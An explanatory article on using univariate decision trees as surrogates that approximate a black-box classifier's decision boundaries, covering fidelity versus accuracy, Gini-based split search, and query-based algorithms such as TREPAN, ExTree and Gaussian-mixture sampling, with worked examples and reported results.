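# Univariate Decision Trees as Surrogates for a Model's Decision Boundaries

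## What is a surrogate decision tree?

A surrogate decision tree is a decision tree fitted to the predictions of another machine-learning model, so that people can read the tree as an approximate description of that model. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a prediction. The original model is usually one that nobody can read directly, such as a neural network with thousands of weights or a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. In *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall (2018) lists "proxy" and "shadow" models as other names for surrogates, and "model extraction" as a name for training one.

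The idea comes from work in the 1990s on extracting rules from neural networks. On many problems, these networks predicted better than readable methods, but users could not see how they reached their predictions. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some means of explanation. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a tree from a network's predictions. They argued that designers and users must understand how a system reaches its decisions to have confidence in it, and that a readable description may also reveal unnoticed relationships in the data. Surrogates have since found more practical uses. The ICO's *Annexe 3*, guidance from the UK data-protection regulator,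 recommends them for diagnosing and improving a model, and for exposing bias and overfitting (learning accidents in the training data).

### Regions and the boundary between them

A classifier is a function that takes a list of feature values and returns one class from a fixed set. Suppose a bank has a model that takes a loan applicant's yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars, and predicts either "repay" or "default". Every applicant is a point in a plane, with income along one axis and debt along the other. The model assigns a class to every point, so it divides the plane into regions where it predicts repayment and regions where it predicts default.

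The decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. Many classifiers compute a probability for each class and predict the most likely one. With two classes, such a model's boundary is where the probability of either class crosses one half. The boundary's location and the class on each side determine the model's predictions.

With two features, one can draw the decision boundary by submitting a fine grid of invented applicants to the model and colouring each point by the answer. Each submission is a query. This quickly becomes impractical as features are added. A grid with ten values for each of twenty features has $10^{20}$ points, and there would be no way to view the result anyway. A tree replaces the picture with a short list of conditions.

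### A tree made of boxes

A univariate decision tree tests one feature at a time. Each test, or univariate split, compares a single feature with a threshold, as in "income at most 30". An input starts at the top of the tree, follows the branch that matches the outcome of each test, and stops at an end node, the leaf, which holds the prediction. A small tree for the loan example might look like this:

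- Income at most 30: predict default.
- Income above 30:
  - Debt at most 20: predict repay.
  - Debt above 20:
    - Income at most 60: predict default.
    - Income above 60: predict repay.

The tree has four leaves. Each covers the points that pass all the tests on the way down to it, and because every test limits one feature, those points form a box. The third leaf, for example, covers incomes above 30 and up to 60 combined with debts above 20. In general, with $d$ features, a leaf covers a set of the form

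$$\{x : a_j < x_j \le b_j \ \text{ for } j = 1, \dots, d\},$$

where some of the limits $a_j$ and $b_j$ may be infinite (the third leaf has no upper limit on debt). The boxes do not overlap, and together they fill the input space.

A tree is itself a classifier, so it has a decision boundary. Here the boundary follows the line income = 30 for debts up to 20, turns along debt = 20 until income reaches 60, and then follows income = 60 upwards. Each segment of this staircase is parallel to one of the axes, which is why univariate splits are also called "axis-parallel". An edge between two boxes is part of the boundary only if their predictions differ. The first and third leaves touch, but both predict default, so the edge between them is not part of the boundary. A test such as "income minus debt at most 25" would draw a slanted line, but it combines two features, so it is a multivariate split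 and can't appear in a univariate tree.

### The recipe

Making a surrogate tree takes four steps.

1. Train the original model on inputs with their true labels, or take a model that somebody has already trained.
2. Submit a set of inputs to the original model and write down its predictions in place of the true labels.
3. Fit a decision tree to those inputs and predictions with an ordinary tree-learning algorithm.
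4. Submit new inputs to both models and count how often they give the same answer.

According to course material from Politecnico di Torino (2024), step 2 can use either the data that trained the original model or a new dataset with a similar distribution. The new dataset needs no true labels, since the original model supplies them. This can help when outcomes take years to observe, as with loans.

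Step 3 involves a compromise. A tree with thousands of leaves might follow the original model closely and still be useless to a reader. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the general aim as choosing the surrogate $g$ that minimises

$$L(g, f) + \lambda R(g),$$

where $f$ is the original model, $L$ measures how badly $g$ matches it, $R$ measures the complexity of $g$ (the number of leaves, say), and $\lambda$ sets how much a simpler tree is worth. In practice people often just cap the size.

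In *Concept Tree*, Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) followed these steps using 134 monthly indicators of the US economy. Their original model was a random forest of 200 trees, trained to classify months by whether the unemployment rate had fallen. They then fitted surrogate trees of at most ten nodes to the forest's predictions. On months that neither model was trained on, a TREPAN tree with single-feature tests gave the same answer as the forest 74% of the time.

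### What the relabelling changes

The table illustrates step 2 with five invented applicants. Its last column gives the predictions of the four-leaf tree above, now used as a surrogate for the bank's model.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | True outcome | Original model predicts | Surrogate tree predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 5 | repaid | default | default |
| B | 45 | 10 | repaid | repay | repay |
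| C | 50 | 35 | defaulted | default | default |
| D | 80 | 30 | defaulted | repay | repay |
| E | 35 | 18 | defaulted | default | repay |

The bank trained its original model on the true outcomes. The surrogate tree's training data use the original model's predictions as labels instead. The two labels match for applicants B, C and E but differ for A and D. For example, A repaid the loan, but the tree's training data list A under "default" because the original model predicted it.

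The finished tree therefore describes the bank's model. Its first test sends everyone with an income of 30 or less to "default", which means that the model, as far as the tree matches it, predicts default for people on low incomes. This is not evidence that people on low incomes actually default, and applicant A did not. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction by comparing surrogates with the toy models of the natural and social sciences. A scientist's toy model has a phenomenon in the world as its target, whereas a surrogate's target is another model.

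The relabelling also discards information. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) gives the example of two inputs to which the original model assigns probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99. Both receive the same class label, so the labels used to fit the tree don't directly show that one input lies almost on the decision boundary and the other may lie far from it.

### Fidelity and accuracy

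Two different questions can now be put to the same tree, and each has its own measure. Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the surrogate and the original model agree. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model's prediction matches the true label. With $g$ for the tree, $f$ for the original model and $y$ for the true label of $x$,

$$\text{fidelity}(g) = P\big(g(x) = f(x)\big), \qquad \text{accuracy}(g) = P\big(g(x) = y\big).$$

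Applicant A shows that fidelity and accuracy can differ. The tree and the original model both predict default, which counts in favour of fidelity, but both are wrong, which counts against accuracy. Over all five rows, the tree agrees with the original model four times and with the true outcome only twice, though five rows are far too few for a real measurement. As Burger points out, a surrogate may reproduce its target's errors, so one has to assess fidelity and accuracy separately.

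They are not unrelated, though. Wherever the tree and the original model give the same class, they are either both right or both wrong, so their accuracies can differ only through the inputs on which they disagree:

$$|\text{accuracy}(g) - \text{accuracy}(f)| \le 1 - \text{fidelity}(g).$$

A tree with high fidelity to a model is about as accurate as that model, even when the model is inaccurate. For example, if a model is 70% accurate, a tree with 95% fidelity to it must be between 65% and 75% accurate on the same distribution.

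A tree can also be right where the original model is wrong. Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on recognizing promoters, stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. Their trees, whose tests could combine several conditions, matched the true labels on 87.6% of test cases but matched the network's predictions on only 85.7%. So on at least 1.9% of the cases the tree was correct and the network was not. This is useful if the tree will be used to detect promoters, but each of these cases is an error if the tree is meant to describe the network.

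In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied surrogates for neural networks that predict numbers instead of classes. Several surrogates had high fidelity to their network but predicted the data worse than simple linear models trained directly on it. Fidelity there measured fit to the network's numerical output, so the bound above does not apply, but high fidelity still should not be mistaken for accuracy.

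*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) uses "fidelity" and "accuracy" interchangeably for a surrogate's agreement with the black box. A reader who sees a surrogate reported with "90% accuracy" should therefore check whether it was compared with the black box's predictions or the true labels.

### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate is meant to match the original model across the whole input space, or at least across the data of interest, while a local surrogate is meant to match it only near one input, typically to explain one decision. The best-known local method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It samples points around the input, runs the original model on them, and fits a simple model, often a linear one, to the results, giving more weight to samples closer to the input.

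Local surrogates have an easier task than global ones. A straight line cannot follow a winding boundary from end to end, but it may follow a short stretch well. *Understanding surrogate explanations* uses this argument to motivate the move from global to local surrogates. However, a local surrogate describes the model only in one region. A global surrogate covers all regions, but *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) notes that it can smooth away regimes in which the original model behaves differently. If the bank's model followed one pattern for most applicants and another for a small group with very large debts, a small global tree could easily miss the second pattern.

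"Near" also needs a definition, because the measured error can depend on the size of the neighbourhood. Burger fitted local surrogates around 50 points close to a neural network's decision boundary and compared their probabilities with the network's. The mean squared difference was 0.054 over the full sampled neighbourhoods but 0.109 close to the points, so the surrogates matched the network less closely where they were supposed to explain it.

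Trees can serve in either role. A tree that is to describe a model's decision boundaries as a whole is a global surrogate.

### Querying a model and reading its weights

The four-step recipe needs only inputs and the original model's predictions for them. A model is a black box to anyone who can only submit inputs and read outputs, and *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretability, calls methods that work under this restriction "model-agnostic". The same recipe can therefore be used if a random forest replaces the bank's neural network. Craven and Shavlik similarly noted that TREPAN could extract trees from other opaque models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by looking up the most similar known cases.

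White-box methods use full access to the model, such as the weights of a network or the thresholds stored in a forest. Rule-extraction researchers call methods that analyze a network unit by unit "decompositional" and methods that use only its inputs and outputs "pedagogical". Access to a model's internals gives more information, but methods that use it usually make assumptions about those internals. Craven and Shavlik observed that several early white-box algorithms assumed each hidden unit of the network behaved roughly like an on-off switch. The extracted rules are worse where that is a poor approximation.

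For some kinds of model, a white-box method can guarantee that the surrogate agrees with the original model on every input in the domain, a property called functional equivalence. Vidal and Ferry distinguish surrogates that must have this property from those that must agree with the model only on a finite set of inputs. The methods they describe for building equivalent trees use the known structure of a tree ensemble. A surrogate tree fitted to a black box is based on a finite list of queries and answers, so the tree-learning algorithm can only estimate where the boundary runs between queried points.

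## How does a tree fitted to a model's outputs recover its decision boundaries?

A tree-learning algorithm looks for the decision boundary indirectly, by searching the labelled inputs for thresholds that separate the predicted classes. Where a threshold separates them well, the model's predictions change at or near it. Most algorithms are greedy. They pick the best single split of the current data, divide the data there, and repeat the search in each part without revising earlier splits.

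### Scoring a split with Gini impurity

To compare candidate splits, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed the classes in a node are. A common one is Gini impurity. If the original model gives class $k$ to a share $p_k$ of the inputs in node $N$, then

$$G(N) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

Gini impurity is the chance that two inputs picked at random from the node have different predicted classes. It is zero when the node contains only one class. With two classes, it peaks at 0.5 when each class has half of the inputs.

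A useful split leaves less impurity behind than there was before. Write $P(N)$ for the share of all inputs that reach $N$. The gain from dividing $N$ into $L$ and $R$ is

$$\text{gain} = P(N)\,G(N) - P(L)\,G(L) - P(R)\,G(R).$$

Suppose the inputs are spread uniformly over the unit square, and a model predicts class 1 when $x_1$ exceeds 0.6 and $x_2$ exceeds 0.3, and class 0 otherwise. The class 1 region is a 0.4 by 0.7 rectangle that covers 28% of the square, so the Gini impurity at the root is $1 - 0.28^2 - 0.72^2 = 0.4032$. The table compares four possible first splits.

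| Split | Impurity × share, lower side | Impurity × share, upper side | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ at 0.5 | 0 | 0.2464 | 0.1568 |
| $x_1$ at 0.6 | 0 | 0.1680 | 0.2352 |
| $x_1$ at 0.7 | 0.1260 | 0.1260 | 0.1512 |
| $x_2$ at 0.3 | 0 | 0.3360 | 0.0672 |

In the second row, every point with $x_1$ up to 0.6 is class 0, so that side has no impurity. The other side holds 40% of the square, and 70% of that side is class 1, which gives an impurity of 0.42 and a weighted impurity of $0.4 \times 0.42 = 0.168$. Moving the threshold to 0.5 or 0.7 lowers the gain. Among splits on $x_1$, the gain is largest at the model's own threshold, so a search for the largest gain can locate a boundary.

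The algorithm thus splits $x_1$ at 0.6 first. The lower side needs no more work. On the upper side, a split of $x_2$ at 0.3 leaves two pure nodes and gains the remaining 0.168. The two gains add up to 0.4032, the whole impurity of the root, and the finished tree has three leaves:

- $x_1$ at most 0.6: class 0.
- $x_1$ above 0.6 and $x_2$ at most 0.3: class 0.
- $x_1$ above 0.6 and $x_2$ above 0.3: class 1.

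### Reading the boundary from the leaves

As in the loan tree, the boundary runs only where leaves with different classes touch. Two leaves touch when the upper limit of one on some feature equals the lower limit of the other, and their ranges overlap on every other feature. The class 1 leaf touches the first leaf along $x_1 = 0.6$, for $x_2$ between 0.3 and 1. It touches the second leaf along $x_2 = 0.3$, for $x_1$ between 0.6 and 1. These two segments form an L, which is exactly the model's boundary.

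A tree that split $x_2$ first would have different boxes but the same L, so the order of the tests depends on where the inputs lie, not just on the boundary. If 90% of inputs had $x_1$ above 0.6 instead of 40%, with $x_2$ still uniform and independent of $x_1$, the gains would be 0.0882 for $x_1$ and 0.3402 for $x_2$, and the algorithm would start with $x_2$. The feature at the top of a surrogate tree therefore reflects both the model and the inputs chosen to query it.

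### How precisely can a threshold be placed?

The calculation above used exact areas. With a finite sample, any threshold between two neighbouring sampled values divides the sample in the same way, so algorithms usually take the midpoint. Craven (1996) explains in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that TREPAN considers only midpoints between examples of different classes. This does not exclude the best split, because Fayyad and Irani had proved that information gain, a relative of Gini gain, is always highest at such a point.

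In *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, Dancey (2008) gives an example in which the best threshold is 0.5, but the nearest sampled points are at 0.4 and 0.8, so the midpoint rule gives 0.6. With more samples, the nearest points are at 0.45 and 0.6, and the midpoint moves to 0.525. If the true threshold lies between the two nearest points, the error is at most half the distance between them.

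With $n$ points spread uniformly over the unit interval, the average distance between neighbours is $1/(n+1)$, or about 0.01 for 100 points and 0.001 for 1,000. Someone who can query the model could locate a threshold much more precisely by bisection, which repeatedly queries the middle of the gap and keeps the half in which the class changes. Ten queries would shrink a gap of 0.4 to less than 0.0004 if the class changes only once along the line. TREPAN and the other tree-growing methods below draw random inputs instead. This is less precise for any one threshold, but the same inputs can be used to compare splits on every feature.

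### A boundary that greedy growth misses

Now suppose that a point belongs to class 1 when exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ exceeds 0.5. The unit square then looks like a two-by-two chessboard. A tree with four leaves can represent it exactly by splitting on $x_1$ at 0.5 and then splitting each half on $x_2$ at 0.5.

A greedy algorithm has no reason to make the first of these splits. Half of the square is class 1, so the root impurity is 0.5. For any value of $x_1$, exactly half of the values of $x_2$ give class 1. Wherever one puts a threshold $t$ on $x_1$, both sides are therefore still half class 1, and the gain is

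$$0.5 - 0.5t - 0.5(1-t) = 0.$$

The same holds for $x_2$. All of the benefit comes one step later, when each of the two splits on $x_2$ gains 0.25.

The result depends on the stopping rule. An algorithm that stops when no split has any gain returns a single leaf, which agrees with the model on half of the square. If the algorithm continues instead, chance determines where it puts its first threshold in a finite sample. Suppose it splits $x_1$ at 0.3. In the larger part, splitting $x_2$ at 0.5 now has a gain of 0.064, because the two classes no longer balance on each side of that threshold, and further splits of $x_1$ at 0.5 separate the classes. This tree recovers the boundary, but it needs six leaves, and the model's predictions do not change at its top threshold of 0.3. Comparing the classes of neighbouring leaves keeps a reader from mistaking such a threshold for part of the boundary.

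Dancey tested a similar case using the Monk's problems, a set of artificial tasks about robots with six attributes. In the second problem, a robot belongs to the class if exactly two attributes have their first listed value, so no single attribute reveals much. C4.5, a standard tree-learning algorithm, classified 65% of robots correctly after training on 169 labelled examples, slightly worse than the 67% from always choosing the more common class. A neural network learned the rule perfectly, and a surrogate tree grown with extra queries to the network also classified all 432 possible robots correctly, so the two were functionally equivalent. The surrogate algorithm kept splitting until each node held one class, however little a split gained, and the input space was small enough for queries to cover nearly all of it. For a model with many continuous features, queries could not cover the space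 this fully, and the tree would not be equivalent to the model.

### Why deep nodes run short of data

If each split halves a sample of $n$ inputs, a node $d$ levels below the root has about $n/2^d$ of them. A data set of 303 heart patients, which Craven and Shavlik used, would leave about 38 patients per node after three levels of splits. With so few points, the gaps between neighbouring values of a feature are wide, and an irrelevant feature can separate the classes well by chance.

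Another of the robot problems shows the second effect. A robot belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or if its jacket is red. C4.5 had 124 examples and sensibly split on jacket colour first, which correctly classified the 29 robots with red jackets. This left 95 examples for the three other colours. For green jackets, C4.5 next split on whether the robot wore a tie and then on whether it smiled, neither of which affects the class. Dancey calls these "phantom" relationships. C4.5's tree classified 76% of all robots correctly. Dancey's algorithm generated 500 more robots at each node and labelled them with a trained network. Its tree compared head and body shape for each of the three other colours and made no errors.

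This remedy works only for surrogates, because an invented patient has a predicted class but no true diagnosis.

### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik built TREPAN around this possibility. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Label the training inputs with the network's predictions and put them all in the root.
2. Choose the unexpanded node where further splitting could improve fidelity the most.
3. Generate inputs that would reach this node and query the network for their classes, until there are at least 1,000 inputs to base the split on, including the training inputs.
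4. Find the single-feature test that best separates the classes, and then try to improve it by adding further conditions.
5. Create the child nodes. A child becomes a leaf if queries indicate with high probability that it covers only one class; otherwise it joins the queue.
6. Return to step 2 until the queue is empty or the tree reaches its size limit, which was 15 internal nodes (nodes with a test) in the experiments.

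In step 3, the generated inputs must satisfy every test on the path from the root. For the loan tree's leaf with incomes above 30 and up to 60 and debts above 20, TREPAN would draw an income from the distribution of incomes in the training data, restricted to that range, and then draw a debt above 20 in the same way. It estimates these distributions with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on each observed value and adds the curves up. For categorical features, it uses the frequencies in the training data.

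TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can produce combinations that hardly ever occur, such as Dancey's example of a house with one bedroom and five bathrooms. Craven tried to reduce this problem by re-estimating the distributions from the training inputs inside a node when they differed significantly from the distributions higher in the tree. In six test domains, this made almost no difference to fidelity.

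For step 2, TREPAN ranks each node $N$ by

$$\text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N)),$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity refers to those inputs only. If 40% of inputs reach one node and the tree agrees with the network on 90% of them, the score is 0.04. A node with 10% of the inputs and 50% agreement scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. The score is the share of all inputs that end up in this node and get the wrong class, and hence the most that expanding the node could add to the tree's fidelity.

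The additional conditions in step 4 produce an m-of-n test, which is satisfied when at least $m$ of its $n$ conditions hold, for example two of "income above 60", "debt at most 20" and "age above 40". The test is not univariate, but each condition concerns one feature, so the boundary still runs parallel to the axes. A leaf may now cover several boxes joined together. This two-of-three test would take five internal nodes if written with univariate splits. An m-of-n test can also have some gain on the chessboard. For example, "$x_1$ above 0.5 or $x_2$ at most 0.5" isolates one field and gains 0.167.

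Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets. In their results table, they count a single-feature test as one symbol and an m-of-n test as $n$ symbols.

| Data set | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Internal nodes | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 |
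| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 |

On all four data sets, the TREPAN trees predicted the true labels more accurately than C4.5 trees grown directly from those labels. The difference was largest for heart disease, at 81.8% against 71.0%. The TREPAN trees were also small, whereas the C4.5 trees for protein-coding DNA averaged 155 internal nodes, though part of this difference in size is due to TREPAN's longer tests. Fidelity was lowest for promoters, where, according to Craven, the networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 features and only a fairly large tree could have represented them.

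### Which parts of TREPAN matter

Craven removed or replaced parts of the algorithm one at a time and measured fidelity in six domains as trees grew to at most 31 internal nodes.

| Change to TREPAN | Effect on fidelity |
|---|---|
| Single-feature tests only | Lower in most domains for the same number of nodes |
| No generated inputs | Clearly lower in three domains, similar in two, higher in one |
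| Generated inputs spread uniformly over the input space | Considerably lower in three domains |
| Growth one level at a time instead of best-first | Almost no difference |

The first row matters most for univariate surrogates. For promoters, a tree with one m-of-n test had higher fidelity than much larger trees of single-feature tests. Counting nodes favours the m-of-n trees, since one node may contain many conditions, but a reader who insists on single-feature tests should still expect lower fidelity or a larger tree.

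Querying the model on generated inputs does not always help. It helped with heart disease but made little difference for protein-coding DNA, where there were already about 20,000 examples. In a domain with telephone data, it reduced fidelity from over 95% to 89.3%. Craven attributes this to dependencies among many of the features, which made the samples misleading when each feature was drawn separately. Queries are useful if they resemble the inputs on which fidelity will be measured. Otherwise, they can lead the tree to fit irrelevant regions.

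Craven also examined where the trees and networks still disagreed. One network controlled simulated elevators by estimating the values of stopping at a floor and of continuing, then choosing the action with the higher value. A TREPAN tree with only four internal nodes agreed with it in 89% to 92% of situations, depending on the traffic. Most disagreements occurred near the network's decision boundary, where its two estimates were nearly equal, so the tree matched the boundary's general course but not its exact position. A second network, which predicted exchange rates, was harder to approximate. Its forecasts clustered around zero, the dividing line between "up" and "down", so small fluctuations kept changing the predicted class. The first split brought fidelity to nearly 80%, and later splits hardly improved it.

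### ExTree, a version with ordinary splits

Dancey's algorithm, ExTree, generates inputs as TREPAN does but drops the m-of-n tests. Each test uses one feature, with a threshold if the feature is continuous or one branch per value if it is categorical. ExTree grows the tree until its nodes are pure or cannot be split. It then prunes the tree by replacing a subtree with a leaf wherever this lowers the error on a validation set, which can include newly generated inputs.

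Dancey tested ExTree on a curved boundary by training a network on 100 random points to tell whether a point lies below a sine wave. Without generated inputs, the tree had 5 leaves and 84% fidelity. It had 7 leaves and 89% fidelity with 100 generated inputs, and 11 leaves and 94% fidelity with 200. The tree approximates the curve with a staircase, so a closer match requires more steps, however good the sample is.

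Dancey also ran ExTree on twelve standard data sets, using as many generated inputs as original ones. Fidelity ranged from 70.8% for locating a patient's primary tumour, a task with 21 classes, to 97.0% for classifying iris flowers. For heart disease it was 92.3%, close to TREPAN's 94.1%, although the two experiments used different networks and slightly different versions of the data.

Dancey's results also show the separate effects of relabelling and queries. Relabelling the training data with the network's predictions raised fidelity by an average of 5.8 percentage points over the twelve data sets, compared with C4.5 trees grown on the true labels. Adding four generated inputs for every original one raised it by another 2.3 points on average, but this gain varied widely between data sets. Fidelity rose from 84.4% to 92.2% on a set of only 57 labour contracts, but fell slightly on the sonar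 and animal classification sets. Dancey suspects that the extra inputs improved the match in parts of the input space where the test data had few points, but worsened it where the test data had more.

### Sampling inside a leaf

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, developed a univariate method that changes how the inputs are generated. Their algorithm first fits a mixture of $K$ Gaussian distributions to the training inputs:

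$$p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \phi_j \prod_{i=1}^{d} \mathcal{N}(x_i;\, \mu_{ji}, \sigma_{ji}^2).$$

Each component $j$ is a cluster with weight $\phi_j$, and it has a centre $\mu_{ji}$ and a spread $\sigma_{ji}$ on each feature $i$. Features are independent within a cluster, but the mixture as a whole can represent some dependence between them. For example, if large and small houses form separate clusters, the mixture will rarely generate a house with one bedroom and five bathrooms. TREPAN doesn't capture this dependence at the root, where it draws each feature separately from its overall distribution.

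The algorithm then needs random inputs that fall into a particular leaf. The leaf is a box with limits $s_i$ and $t_i$ on each feature, so the probability that an input comes from cluster $j$ and lies in the box is

$$\phi_j \prod_{i=1}^{d} \big(F_{ji}(t_i) - F_{ji}(s_i)\big),$$

where $F_{ji}(v)$ is the chance that an input from cluster $j$ has a value of at most $v$ on feature $i$. The algorithm picks a cluster in proportion to these probabilities and draws each feature from that cluster's normal distribution, cut off at the limits of the box. Take a single feature with two equally common clusters centred at 0.2 and 0.8, both with a spread of 0.1, and a leaf for values above 0.6. About 98% of the upper cluster lies in the leaf but only 0.003% of the lower one, so practically every draw will come from the upper cluster. The simple product in the formula depends on the splits being univariate.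 A slanted edge would tie the limits on one feature to the value of another.

The rest of the algorithm resembles the greedy procedure described at the start. For each leaf, it draws $n$ inputs, queries the model, and estimates the Gini gain of the possible splits. It then expands the leaf with the highest gain. This favors leaves where a single split can begin to correct the most errors, whereas TREPAN ranks leaves by how many errors they contain.

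An older approach to the same problem is rejection sampling: draw inputs from the whole distribution and throw away those that don't reach the leaf. According to Bastani and colleagues, this is what Breiman and Shang did in their "born-again trees" of 1996. If one input in a thousand reaches a leaf, collecting 1,000 usable inputs takes about a million draws. The truncated sampler takes 1,000. (Vidal and Schiffer (2020) later used the similar name "born-again tree ensembles" for a different task, finding a simpler classifier that faithfully reproduces a tree ensemble.)

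Bastani and colleagues compared their new method with rejection sampling on a random forest that predicts diabetes risk from 384 features and on a controller that balances a pole on a cart. Both methods used the same Gaussian mixture, so the comparison isolates the effect of sampling. The new method's trees matched the original model more closely at every tree size. The researchers attribute this to the deeper levels, where rejection sampling could not supply many new points. The new method's trees also varied less between runs.

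### What the convergence theorem promises

With unlimited samples, the algorithm would know every gain exactly. Bastani and colleagues call the tree it would then build the exact greedy tree, $T^*$. Their theorem concerns $\hat{T}$, the tree built from $n$ samples per node. For any $\varepsilon > 0$ and $\delta > 0$, there is an $n$ such that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$P\big(\hat{T}(x) \ne T^*(x)\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

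With enough samples, the extracted tree agrees almost everywhere with the exact greedy tree. The proof assumes that the input distribution has a continuous, bounded density and a bounded range, and that no two splits tie for the best gain. For simplicity, it also assumes complete trees of a fixed depth.

The theorem does not promise that the tree approaches the original model $f$. The disagreement with $f$ has two possible sources:

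$$P(\hat{T} \ne f) \le P(\hat{T} \ne T^*) + P(T^* \ne f).$$

Sampling shrinks the first term on the right. The second stays as it is, however many queries one makes, because it comes from the size limit, the greedy choice of splits and the restriction to single features. The chessboard is an extreme case. Its best gain at the root is zero, so the exact greedy tree stops there and disagrees with the model on half of the inputs. (Strictly, the theorem does not even cover this case, since all first splits tie.)

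Moving the chessboard's threshold on $x_2$ from 0.5 to 0.45 breaks the tie. Splitting $x_1$ at 0.5 is now the best first split, and the exact greedy tree recovers the model with four leaves. But the gain of that first split is only 0.005. With 200 samples, a useless split has an apparent gain of about 0.0025 on average by chance, and the largest apparent gain among many useless splits will be higher. The theorem guarantees that the right split can be found with enough samples, but doesn't give an estimate of how many are needed. It also measures agreement on inputs from the fitted Gaussian mixture, which may differ from the inputs the model receives in use.

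### Results against CART

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with trees from CART, a standard greedy algorithm that uses only the available data. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), a shorter workshop paper by the same three researchers, adds that CART was given the original model's predictions as labels and that both methods produced trees with 31 nodes (16 leaves). The comparison therefore shows what the generated inputs add to relabelling the available data.

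For classification, the F1 score measured how well the tree matched the model. For a given class, F1 combines precision, the share of the tree's assignments to that class that the model also makes, with recall, the share of the model's assignments to it that the tree also makes. A perfect match scores 1, but F1 is not the percentage of inputs on which the tree and the model agree.

| Data set | Original model | Their method | CART |
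|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | Random forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | Neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | Random forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | Neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |

Their method also did better on the six other problems, which involved numerical prediction and control. For a controller that drives a car up a hill, for example, the trees chose the same action as the original in 81.3% of cases, against 78.6% for CART. The advantage is consistent but mostly small. It is largest on the prostate cancer data set, which has only 97 patients. This fits the idea that queries help most when training data are scarce.

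### Newer query methods

Some recent methods avoid the greedy search altogether, at the price of stronger assumptions about the original model. Huang and Jin (2025), in *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees*, assume that the black box is itself a decision tree of known depth $d$ over $n$ yes-or-no features. There are then

$$n^{2^d - 1} \cdot 2^{2^d}$$

candidate trees, since each of the $2^d - 1$ internal nodes tests one of $n$ features and each of the $2^d$ leaves has one of two classes. Their algorithm looks for the query that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, submits it, and discards every candidate that gives a different answer from the black box. As it compares whole trees, a first split without any gain is no obstacle.

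With three features and depth two, there are 432 candidate trees. In the worked example, seven queries reduced these to 216, 108, 72, 35, 17, 9 and finally 1. But three yes-or-no features allow only eight different inputs, so the method saved only one query compared with trying them all. The largest experiment, with five features and depth four, started from about $2 \times 10^{15}$ candidates, but it too had few possible inputs, just 32. Before each query, the algorithm also has to score every input it has not yet queried, which becomes impractical as features are added. The algorithm shows how to choose informative queries, but it cannot yet replace TREPAN or the Gaussian-mixture method on models with continuous features. If the black box is not a tree of the assumed depth, there may also be no candidate that fits the answers.

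*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) also focuses on original models that are trees or forests. Its algorithm, TRA, reached higher fidelity with fewer queries than the earlier extraction attacks it was compared with.

Another idea is to get more information from each query, such as the input's distance from the boundary, which might help a surrogate place its thresholds. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026) tried this by training copies of black-box models on signed distances to the decision boundary, where the sign gives the side. Copies made with gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, showed no significant gain in fidelity. The result may not hold for a single readable tree, since these copies were ensembles, but it gives little reason to expect that distances alone would make one much more faithful.

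## What does a homogeneous leaf show about the model?

A leaf gives one prediction for its whole box, but the original model may predict several classes within that box. If the model predicts the same class for every input in the box, the leaf is homogeneous, and the conditions on its path form a rule about the model. For example, if the loan tree's leaf for incomes up to 30 is homogeneous, the bank's model predicts default for everyone with an income in that range, whatever their debt.

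The loan tree's leaf for incomes above 30 and debts up to 20 is mixed. It contains applicants B and E, and the bank's model predicts "repay" for B but "default" for E. The decision boundary must cross this box because the straight line from B to E stays inside it, and the class has to change somewhere along that line. The boundary doesn't cross a homogeneous leaf and can only run along its edges.

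One pair like B and E proves that a leaf is mixed. Showing that a leaf is homogeneous is harder, because the claim covers every input in the box, including untested ones. The evidence for homogeneity varies greatly in strength. The training inputs in the leaf may share a class, new queries may all return that class, or a proof may exclude any other class.

### When only the training inputs agree

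A leaf is homogeneous on the sample if the original model gave all of the leaf's training inputs the same class. On its own, this is weak evidence that the model gives that class throughout the leaf's box, because many leaves hold only a few inputs. If the model disagreed with the leaf on 20% of the box, five random inputs from the box would still all agree with the leaf with probability $0.8^5$, or 33%.

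The tree-learning algorithm chose the limits of the box because they separate the classes in the training sample. The training inputs are therefore not a random test of the leaf, and their agreement inside it is partly a product of the search for those limits.

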